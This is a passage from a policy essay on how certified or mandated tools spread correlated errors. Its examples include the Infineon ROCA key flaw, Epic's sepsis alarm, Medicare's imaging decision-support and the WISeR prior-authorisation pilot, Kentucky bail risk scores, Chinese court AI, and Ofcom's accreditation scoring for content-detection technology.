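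S&P's warning is sound, even though S&P has an interest in lighter supervision. An agency that expects extra scrutiny whenever its ratings differ from the others' has a reason to stay close to them, which makes their errors more correlated. Agreement is also poor evidence of accuracy. Before 2008, Moody's and S&P typically gave CDOs AAA tranches of identical size, so they would have done well on a test of agreement. The NAIC responds in *Questions and Responses for the Proposed Credit Rating Provider Due Diligence Framework* that disagreement would lead only to further testing and would not be a finding against anyone. That weakens the incentive to conform, but an agency may still prefer to avoid the testing.

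Fitch's alternative is better in principle, but many private loans are too new to have a useful record of defaults. The most promising check in the draft compares a bond's interest rate when first sold with the rates on other bonds of the same rating, so it uses investors' opinions as well as the agencies'. AAA tranches of CDOs paid more than AAA corporate bonds, so this kind of check might have flagged them.

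The legal objection is that the plan would have states judge rating methods, which federal law forbids them to regulate. Jake Garn, the Utah regulator who leads the work, replied that the NAIC would not tell agencies how to do their jobs and was only becoming a better-informed user of ratings. Using ratings does differ from regulating them, since a user can choose to stop relying on them. But an agency whose ratings the NAIC stopped accepting would be much less useful to insurers, so it would have good reason to treat the NAIC's preferences as rules.

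The plan was still a draft after the working group met on 12 August 2026. The group directed NAIC staff to revise the draft with PwC, and the NAIC has said the timing of adoption depends on the revisions. Even after adoption, agencies already on the list would keep provisional acceptance for three years while the NAIC reviewed them.

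## A certified security chip and a hospital sepsis alarm that failed in many places

From 2012 or earlier until 2017, certified security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated weak cryptographic keys, and governments had put these chips in identity cards. This happened even though a chip should be easier to certify than a bond, since a laboratory can test it before anyone buys it and its security doesn't depend on house prices. In 2021, researchers in Michigan reported that an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, had missed two-thirds of the cases at their own hospital. The alarm was available in hundreds of American hospitals. It was not certified itself, but it came with certified record-keeping software.

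### Keys that an attacker could work out

The chips made keys for RSA, a widely used method of encrypting messages and signing documents. To make a key pair, a chip picks two very large prime numbers and multiplies them. It keeps the primes secret and publishes their product as part of the public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the holder of the private key, which depends on the primes, can produce one. The method is secure as long as nobody can work out the primes from their product.

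To save time, Infineon's software generated primes that all shared a structure, which made them much easier to recover. According to *ROCA* (2017), a notice by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without touching the card, then sign documents as somebody else. For keys of a common length, the calculation would have cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing.

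Every RSA key that the software generated had the flaw, which did not come from a bad batch of chips or a faulty random number generator. The correlation between one card's error and another's was therefore 1.

### Why the certificates did not help

The chips held certificates under FIPS 140-2, an American government standard, and the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Under the Common Criteria, a manufacturer describes what its product is meant to protect, and an independent laboratory checks the product against that description. The chips had reached the fifth of the scheme's seven assurance levels and met some additional requirements.

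European law gave such certificates legal force. In the EU, a "qualified" electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one and requires a certified device. A country that wanted its citizens to sign contracts online this way needed certified cards, but it could choose the manufacturer.

The security company RSA, which shares the method's name, argued in *ROCA* (2017) that nobody who understood certification should be shocked. A certificate shows only that the manufacturer implemented a particular function securely, and the laboratory ignores whatever the description leaves out. This is true in general but explains only part of the failure. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) traced the flaw through the certification documents and found chip certificates that listed the faulty RSA library by its version number, so the library seems to have been within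 the scope of the evaluation.

Another explanation from Infineon, reported in Flaherty's *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*, was that the researchers had used new mathematical methods to exploit its time-saving algorithm. This is partly reasonable, because a laboratory can only test a product against attacks that somebody has thought of. But the researchers found the flaw by generating many keys on various smartcards and studying their statistical properties, without taking the chip apart or reading its code. An evaluator could have done the same, though it is hard to know whether any tried, since the laboratories keep their tests and results confidential.

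Certification had some value. Janovsky and colleagues found that, across all Common Criteria products, those with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.28), though not noticeably fewer of them.

### One library under many certificates

Manufacturers often build one certified product on top of another. For example, a passport application runs on a smartcard, which runs on a chip. If the chip is already certified, the smartcard's maker only has to show that the card uses it correctly, not evaluate the chip's security again. An evaluation usually costs hundreds of thousands of euros, so manufacturers have a reason to choose a chip that is already certified, and their products then share its flaws.

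Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, mapped these connections among 5,394 certified products. An Infineon chip with the faulty library had the widest reach, with 77 other certified products relying on it directly or indirectly. More than 10% of all certified products relied on at least one of about a dozen chips. The chips with the widest reach also tended to have higher assurance levels, so the products evaluators had examined most thoroughly were often the ones whose failure would do the most damage. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a product that borrows only part of a chip's design may escape its flaw. When the researchers checked 245 of the references by hand, only 69% meant that one product used the other as a whole component.

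The connections were hard to see in 2017. The researchers found the flaw at the end of January, told Infineon within days and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. On 20 June an incident report from an Austrian e-health provider went to every EU member state. It named two vulnerable products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity card used a different Infineon chip, with its own certificate from the French authorities. In their 2023 study, Janovsky and colleagues followed the references from the two products in the report and found more than a hundred related certificates, but not Estonia's. Only someone who knew that the two chips contained the same library could have connected them.

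*ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) reports that Estonia learned of the flaw on 30 August, seven months after its discovery. The warning came from the researchers, not from the manufacturer or the EU's notification system. A government that had bought two chips with separate certificates to spread its risk could have ended up with the same faulty software in both.

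### How Estonia recovered

About 800,000 Estonian cards had the flaw. On the night of 3 November 2017, the government suspended the digital certificates on 760,000 of them, equal to about half the population, as ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* reported. The other cardholders had probably already renewed. The suspended cards remained valid as physical identification, but their holders could no longer use them to sign documents or log in to services. The government knew of no identity theft, but it acted because the flaw was now public and affected far more than Estonia, which gave criminals around the world a reason to exploit it.

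The government had waited two months because it had no replacement for the card. Close to 5,000 public and private services relied on it, and most could no longer go back to handwritten signatures, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). Revoking the certificates in September would have disrupted health records, tax services and payments.

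The cards also contained software for a second method, elliptic curve cryptography, which did not have the flaw. Engineers wrote an update that switched the cards to it, and cardholders could install the update at home with an ordinary card reader. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, says the solution was chosen quickly, mainly because there were few alternatives. Most of the time went into testing the software and preparing other organisations' systems to accept the new keys. During the first weekend of the suspension, renewal was limited to about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, such as doctors and court officials, according to ID.ee (2017), the government's identity card website. Documents signed earlier stayed valid because each had a time stamp from before the flaw became known.

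The certificate had not protected Estonia from the error. The Estonian Information System Authority acknowledged that the country would have suffered much more without the second method on the card. That method helped because it worked differently from the software that had failed.

Other countries had fewer options. The authority says that they revoked their certificates instead of suspending them, and it lists identity documents with the same flaw in Slovakia, Austria, Poland, Bulgaria, Kosovo, Italy, Taiwan, Spain, Brazil and Malaysia. The flaw also affected security chips in Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu computers, as well as devices that employees use to log in to company networks. The authority estimates that a billion chips or more were affected. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017), the discoverers' paper, gives an estimate of at least tens of millions of devices in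 its abstract.

European law did not create this monoculture on its own. It required certification but did not specify Infineon chips, and the flawed library was just as common in laptops and in countries outside the EU. The law did make a failed card harder to replace, because an uncertified card could not make a qualified signature.

### Certified records and the spread of one supplier

In the United States, under the HITECH Act of 2009, Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurer for people with low incomes) paid extra to hospitals that used certified electronic health records in approved ways. From 2015, Medicare reduced its payments to hospitals that did not. A few suppliers came to dominate the market. By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems were customers of the largest supplier, Epic Systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate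 than claimed*.

The payment rule is not clearly to blame for this concentration. It did not favour Epic by name, and many competing products had certificates. Hospitals also have ordinary reasons to converge on one supplier. Replacing a record system is expensive, exchanging records is easier with a neighbouring hospital that uses the same software, and hospitals that merge usually want a single system.

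The rule may still have helped the largest suppliers. It made thousands of hospitals buy or upgrade within a few years, which favored companies that could already handle big installations, and certification costs were harder for small competitors to bear. A good test would compare suppliers' market shares in hospitals that could receive the payments with their shares in those that could not, such as psychiatric hospitals. Without that comparison, the timing shows only that the rule and the market's concentration coincided. The rule probably sped up concentration that would have happened anyway.

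The rule's connection to the sepsis alarm is even weaker, because hospitals could receive the payments without switching the alarm on. But federal agencies also judged hospitals on their sepsis rates, so hospitals wanted a way to find cases early, and Epic's customers already had one in their software.

### What the alarm missed

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. It used a statistical formula that Epic had developed from about 405,000 patient encounters. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that the data came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had evaluated it adequately.

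In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The usual measure of such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

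When set to go off at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the alarm missed 67% of sepsis cases, yet it went off for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so a nurse would have had to check about eight of them to find one with sepsis.

The two sets of results differ partly because each side measured success differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

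The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 Michigan patients, which confirmed that the model looked accurate partly because it detected signs of doctors' suspicions. An alarm that relies on doctors' suspicions is not an independent check, and it is least useful when the doctor has missed the disease. The 2021 figures fit this explanation, since patients received antibiotics on time in 660 of the 843 sepsis cases the alarm caught.

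### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients across all possible thresholds.

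Epic's better argument was that the alarm would have identified 183 patients with sepsis in the Michigan data who had not received antibiotics on time and might otherwise have been missed. Finding them would have meant responding to 6,971 alarms, or 38 for each of these patients. That might be worthwhile if a check takes two minutes, but much less so if nurses learn to ignore the alarm.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which used a different type of model and could be adjusted to each hospital's patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. It performed better than the original, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. But when each site set the alarm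 to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If a regulator had certified the model with one national threshold, the alarm would have gone off far too often in some hospitals or far too rarely in others. Hospitals differ too much for a single validation to show that the model works in all of them. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the original version of the model also performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Because the model's accuracy depended on the patients, its errors were not perfectly correlated across hospitals.

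Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays in a Boston-area network. The AUC was 0.86 by the usual method, which takes each patient's highest score and, for patients who develop sepsis, counts only the hours just before onset. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. There were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly test is closer to what a nurse experiences. Local adjustment would probably have improved the result. Tuttle and colleagues also summarise earlier evaluations of the second version, including one of 35,076 emergency visits that found an AUC of 0.90. Neither 2026 study measured whether the alarm saved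 lives.

### Finding the error and acting on it

Outsiders exposed both errors. The chip flaw had existed for about five years when academic researchers noticed it in keys they had collected for an earlier project. The sepsis model had been on the market for about three years when a customer's own researchers published their evaluation. The chip flaw was in principle much easier to detect, because a computer can recognise a weak key almost instantly. It lasted longer partly because a weak key works normally until somebody breaks it, whereas hospital staff eventually see the sepsis cases that the model missed.

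Once the chip's flaw was public, nobody could reasonably dispute it, because anyone could test a key with the discoverers' free tools. Estonia blocked its cards nine weeks after learning of the problem. The evidence against the sepsis alarm depended on a definition of sepsis, and the supplier contested it. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the alarm, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

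On the other hand, a hospital could turn the alarm off whenever it liked. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. Between the third week before each health system's first case and the third week after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But the increase reached many hospitals within weeks, when staff had little time to handle it.

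Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained about the sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. It didn't need a regulator's permission and didn't lose any payments. If the Medicare payment rule had covered the alarm as well as the records, the hospital would have had to choose between acting on its nurses' complaints and protecting its Medicare income.

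## Rules that made professionals consult an algorithm

A tool's mistake causes harm only when someone acts on it. Since 2011, US Medicare, the state of Kentucky and China's courts have required professionals to consult a computer system before deciding, or have given the decision to a company that uses one. Some professionals largely ignored the system, and others found it hard to disagree with.

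A small extension of the earlier arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that many doctors face the same kind of case, and that each doctor's own judgement is wrong with probability p, independently of everyone else's. A shared tool is also wrong with probability p. It gives an answer in a share c of cases, and each doctor follows an answer with probability f. The correlation between two doctors' errors is then

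r = c f²

The rate at which doctors follow the tool, f, is squared because two doctors share the tool's mistake only if both follow it. If the tool always answers and every doctor follows it, the correlation between their errors is 1. If doctors follow it half the time, the correlation drops to 0.25, and if the tool also has no answer in two-thirds of cases, it drops to 0.08. For 100 decisions with a 5% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors in these three scenarios is 21.8, 11.1 and 6.6.

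The formula assumes that doctors override the tool at random. Doctors will do better than it predicts if they override mainly when the tool is wrong, but overriding mainly when the tool is right will lead to more mistakes than always following it.

### Scans that the software could not rate

Medicare tried compulsory consultation on a small scale before Congress made it national. From October 2011 to October 2013, doctors in a trial had to consult a decision-support system before ordering any of 12 common scans, such as an MRI of the knee or a CT of the brain. The systems contained guidelines and rated orders as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate, according to *RAND study questions whether decision support really works*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. RAND (2015), the research organisation that evaluated the trial, counted 117,348 orders from 3,340 clinicians.

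Five organisations supported the systems in different groups of medical practices, so the trial did not depend on a single supplier. But every system used the same criteria, written by expert panels from the national specialty societies, so a mistaken criterion would have reached every doctor in the trial.

For the first six months, the systems rated orders without showing doctors the results. For the next 18 months, doctors saw the ratings, suggestions for other scans, and links to the supporting documents. The evaluators also looked at a matched group of doctors who did not use the software for Medicare patients, according to a report to Congress by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

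Doctors usually had no advice to follow, because the systems found no relevant criterion for 63.3% of orders in the first period and 66.5% in the second, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS systems still lack imaging appropriateness criteria*. The software can rate an order only if someone has written a criterion for that combination of scan and symptoms, and if the doctor describes the case in terms the software can match. RAND's *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation* (Timbie, Hussey and colleagues, 2014) found only small changes in what doctors ordered and concluded that the missing ratings had limited what the software could achieve.

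Only about a third of orders received ratings, which also limited the damage a bad criterion could do. Under the formula, the correlation could be no more than a third, even if every doctor had followed every rating.

Congress still made consultation a condition of payment for CT, MRI and nuclear medicine scans across the country, through the Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014. To qualify, a developer had to show CMS that its software contained criteria from approved organisations led by health care providers, such as specialty societies, and that it produced a record of each consultation. CMS therefore kept a list of approved software and a list of the approved organisations that wrote the criteria.

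Doctors had to consult the software but did not have to follow its advice. A doctor could comply by opening it, learning that no criterion applied and ordering the scan. If the doctor skipped this step, Medicare would refuse to pay the radiologist or hospital that performed the scan. The ordering doctor risked a penalty only for departing from the criteria unusually often, and that penalty was having to ask for prior authorisation in future.

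These penalties never took effect. CMS postponed the start several times, and from 2020 it ran a test period in which it paid claims whether or not the doctor had consulted the software. In its payment rules for 2024, it paused the programme and rescinded the regulations. CMS had found no workable way to check the consultation details on each claim as it arrived, and it feared that paperwork errors would lead it to refuse payment for legitimate scans. The rule therefore ended before anyone could learn how far doctors nationwide would have deferred to the software.

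### When the reviewer decides

RAND notes that the law behind the imaging trial prohibited prior authorisation. Medicare's AI pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), is a prior authorisation programme. Since 1 January 2026, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval for treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine. A doctor who disagrees with a refusal can appeal but cannot overrule it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contracted companies.

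The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. This reverses the rating agencies' conflict of interest, since these companies gain from denials rather than from favorable ratings. As protections, CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, takes away the company's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and reduces its pay for poor quality scores. But the clinician works for a business that earns more when the denial stands, and the appeal process protects only patients who use it.

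The pilot has changed what doctors do. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA* that compared the six states with others over the first six months. Steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly, so a general decline in treatment is an unlikely explanation. The data include patients outside Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients was probably larger.

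In the imaging trial, by contrast, doctors who were free to ignore the software barely changed what they ordered. The WISeR figures do not show whether the patients who went without treatment needed it. They also do not distinguish requests that a company refused from requests that doctors never made because they expected a refusal or did not want to fill in the forms.

Doctors and patients have complained about the pilot, which some called "horrendous", Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, finds in them widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients. Terzo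 (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports that the lawsuit revealed 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. The number of denials is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests there were and how many deserved approval.

CMS's letters are better evidence of what went wrong, because CMS had no reason to exaggerate. Between January and March, it warned four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all. Ohio's online portal still did not work a month after it was due to open. In Washington, CMS questioned the pattern of denials and had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters.

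The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed a compressed start and denied that the trouble had affected its clinical reviews. Even if that is true, late approvals also do harm. Washington's state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks.

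Most of these faults were administrative, and they differed from state to state. Each state named in the letters had its own contractor, so a broken portal in Ohio did not stop reviews in Texas, and CMS could compare one company's performance with another's. But within a state, every hospital had to wait for the same company.

CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031 and may add companies, regions and services. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it.

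### Kentucky's judges and the risk score

Many of Kentucky's bail judges disregarded a tool that produced a risk score in nearly every case. The state had used some kind of algorithm in pretrial custody decisions since the 1970s. A 2011 law required judges to consider a score that predicted whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime if released. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without money bail, though judges could decide otherwise.

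In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions and releases before and after the law. The kind of bail judges set changed considerably, but the share of defendants released rose only a little, and missed court dates and crimes before trial also rose. Judges then drifted back towards their old habits. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020).

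A comparison over time cannot rule out every other influence on Kentucky's courts, but few of them would cause a sudden change when the law took effect and then a slow return.

*Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society brief by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, also covers Virginia, which adopted risk assessment statewide in 2002. Many judges in Kentucky and Virginia ignored the recommendations that came with the scores. The Intercept reports that nobody in Kentucky oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges who ignored them.

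The tool did influence judges. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013, using a change in the recommendations given to judges that left the predictions the same. If judges had used the tool only for information, their decisions should not have changed. Their decisions did change, so the recommendations had an effect beyond the information in the predictions.

The two findings are compatible, because a recommendation can change the decision in a close case even when judges reject it in many others. It may also protect a judge from blame. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed the official recommendation is easier to defend than one who relied on instinct.

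### What China's judges have to do

The best-known example of a duty to consult court software is also the least certain. In 2022 Xu Jianfeng, director of the information centre of China's Supreme People's Court, published an article on the country's "smart courts" in an engineering journal. Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the system was by then connected to the desk of every working judge, and that it recommended laws, drafted documents and altered what it identified as human errors in verdicts. According to press reports that year, Xu also said that judges must consult the AI in every case and explain in writing if they reject its advice.

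That claim still rests on the press reports. The abstract of *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers joined many separate court systems into one and extended it across the country. It does not mention a duty to consult anything, but an abstract could easily leave one out, so this is only weak evidence against the claim.

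*Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (Du, 2019) describes a top court rule that requires judges to search for similar cases before giving judgment, so that similar cases have similar outcomes. The court expected AI to do much of the searching. The press reports may be a loose description of this narrower rule.

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), issued that December, contradicts the stronger claim. Under this guidance, AI may never replace the judge's decision, its results are for reference only, and users may decline its help or stop using it at any time. *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (Yoo, 2025) quotes a member of the court making the same point, and Caixin Global (2026) reported that in March the court had drawn a "red line" on AI in courtrooms.

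But the same guidance tells courts to develop software that warns when a judgment deviates from the usual standard, and it lists uniformity as a goal. A judge who refuses the AI's help may still have to consider its warnings. The guidance is also not enforceable, according to *China* (2025), a survey by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice of AI in the country's criminal justice system.

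The survey describes one such system in Jiangsu province. The system reads the case file, predicts a sentence and compares it with the judge's. If the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, the system issues a warning. Judges who use similar sentencing software are free to disregard its recommendations.

How free judges are to deviate in practice depends on what happens after a warning. Luo, in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports from fieldwork that judges must justify a deviation to their court's leaders before they can proceed. An official at one provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". In one Jiangsu court, judges said that a system for drafting whole judgments offered "multiple-choice justice". Luo's account is the closest thing to confirmation that some judges must explain themselves, but it comes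 from particular courts and does not establish a rule for every case in the country or measure how often judges give way.

The European Chinese Law Research Hub (2026) describes a study that used data from Shanghai's prosecutors to examine the city's "206" system, which assists with criminal cases. Cases handled with AI took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with AI support, and 65.6% of those recommended without it. The researchers also found that prosecutors who saw the AI's figure first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence.

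The higher acceptance rate could mean that the AI improved the recommendations, or that prosecutors used it in more routine cases, where judges had less to object to. A more troubling possibility is that judges were consulting the same system, which, according to the Oxford survey, produces sentencing recommendations for judges as well as prosecutors. A judge who has seen the same figure as the prosecutor will tend to agree with it even when it is wrong, so the judge's review adds little as a check on the prosecutor's recommendation.

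Chinese provinces and cities have built their own AI systems for courts, so no single system could be wrong everywhere at once. Courts also differ in how well equipped they are. Some of this variety is disappearing. iFlytek, which developed the 206 system with Shanghai's high court, has designed similar ones for Anhui, Guizhou, Henan and other provinces. The South China Morning Post reports that an AI tool from Shenzhen's courts will spread to dozens more cities. Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, up from 495 the year before. That is about three every working day, which leaves little time to justify an unusual sentence in writing.

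### Why some users deferred and others did not

Professionals in Kentucky and in the imaging trial could ignore the tool with almost no consequences, and in both places its effect was small or faded. In the Chinese courts that Luo studied, a judge who departs from the usual result has to take time to justify it and may irritate the people who run the court. Under WISeR, the treating doctor cannot depart from the decision. The clinician who reviews a denial can, but their employer profits if the denial stands.

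It also matters who sees the override and what they can see. A Kentucky judge who releases a defendant despite the predicted risk may read about it in the newspaper, but one who jails a harmless defendant rarely learns that it was unnecessary, because a person in jail cannot prove it. Judges who followed the state's default took the more visible risk, and nobody checked whether they followed it. In China, the software shows a judge's superiors that the judge has departed from its prediction before anyone knows whether the sentence was right. A careful judge with an unusual case gets the same warning as a careless one, and can avoid it by choosing a sentence closer to the prediction.

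When a tool gives no answer, the effect depends on what the rule requires next. The imaging software gave no advice on two-thirds of orders, and doctors proceeded without it, so its errors could not affect those orders. Under WISeR, a company that fails to answer delays the treatment. An outage that would have gone almost unnoticed in the imaging trial could therefore delay care at every hospital in a state.

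These comparisons are rough, because the settings differ in much more than their rules. Kentucky elects its judges, for example, while Chinese judges work in a hierarchy that had ways to enforce conformity long before it adopted AI. The clearest contrast, between the two Medicare schemes, suggests that a duty to consult has much less effect than a power to refuse. Those schemes share an insurer and a health system, though they cover different treatments.

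When professionals rarely defer to a tool, its errors don't spread, but their own judgements may share errors. Kentucky judges, for example, departed from their software in correlated ways. A 2019 study cited by The Intercept found that they were more likely to override a moderate risk score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. According to Stevenson, they treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones.

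## Britain's power to require accredited content-detection technology

An internet company in Britain may have less choice than a Kentucky judge, who could ignore the risk score. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a company to use approved software that looks for terrorism or child sexual abuse content. The company can comply with or without human moderators checking the results. Of the cases so far, this comes closest to a full certified-AI mandate, with an official standard, a list of approved products and a legal order to use one.

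### Who decides, and on what grounds

The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology sets the standard, on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, decides which products meet it. Only then can Ofcom issue a "technology notice" requiring a company to use an accredited product. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), its advice to the government, describes the steps. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

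Before issuing an order, Ofcom must get a report from an expert and send the company a warning notice, so that the company can object. It must also conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate, given how much illegal content the service carries, how harmful that content is and what the company already does about it. To require a particular product, Ofcom must weigh the effects on free expression, privacy and journalism, and consider whether something less intrusive would work. The requirements can last up to three years. The law does not require Ofcom to consider how many other companies already depend on the same product, though it allows Ofcom to do so.

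For child abuse content, a notice can cover private messages as well as public posts. Ofcom's codes of practice cannot recommend scanning private content, and they refer to kinds of technology rather than accredited products. They already recommend that certain services check public images against databases of known abuse images, and a company that follows the codes counts as complying with the law. *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (Ofcom, 2026) reports that Ofcom tightened its rules on this material again in November 2026.

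Each notice goes to a single company, which limits the risk of correlated failure. Ofcom says two services with similar problems will not necessarily get the same notice, and a company whose own software works well is unlikely to get one. A monoculture would develop only if Ofcom ordered many companies to use the same few products, or if companies bought those products to avoid a notice.

Ofcom has probably not accredited any product yet. In February, Ofcom (2026) told Parliament that the power was not active, because the government had not published a standard to assess products against. The UK government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, and Ofcom had said it would develop the accreditation scheme only after that. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC,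 allows 6 to 14 months to set up the scheme and another 4 to 9 months to accredit a product. On that timetable, the first accreditation would come between summer 2027 and summer 2028. Ofcom cannot order anyone to use an accredited product before then.

### Scoring a product

The draft standard that Ofcom sent to the government in May 2026 has 16 objectives, grouped under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The details here come from that draft, which the government was free to change before publishing the final version.

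A developer answers questions about each objective and submits evidence. An assessor gives an answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or seems misleading. The score for an objective is the points earned as a percentage of the points available, and the score for a principle is the same percentage across all its questions. The overall score is

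0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M

where the letters stand for the four principles in the order above. A product must score at least 80 for performance metrics, the objective that covers its error rates, and at least 40 for each of the others. It also needs 60 for each principle and 60 overall.

Suppose a developer seeks accreditation for software that recognises abuse images, and each objective has four questions. Three robust answers and one limited one earn 16 of 20 points, or 80%. Two of each earn 60%, and one robust answer with three limited ones earns 40%.

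| Principle | Scores for its objectives | Score for the principle | Contribution to the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 80, 60, 60, 60 | 65 | 19.5 |
| Fairness | 80, 60, 40 | 60 | 18 |
| Robustness | 80, 80, 60, 60, 40 | 64 | 19.2 |
| Maintainability | 80, 80, 60, 60 | 70 | 7 |

The product passes with an overall score of 63.7, assuming the 80 under technical performance is for performance metrics. If the assessor found one more of the performance metrics answers limited, the 80 would drop to 60 and the product would fail, although its overall score would still be 62.2.

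The overall score is redundant. If every principle scores at least 60, their weighted average is also at least 60, so the weights never affect which products pass.

If the 40 under robustness is for the objective on threats, which include deliberate attempts to fool the software, the product passes with limited evidence on three of the four questions about attacks. That might be acceptable on one small website, but much less so if many platforms had to use the product.

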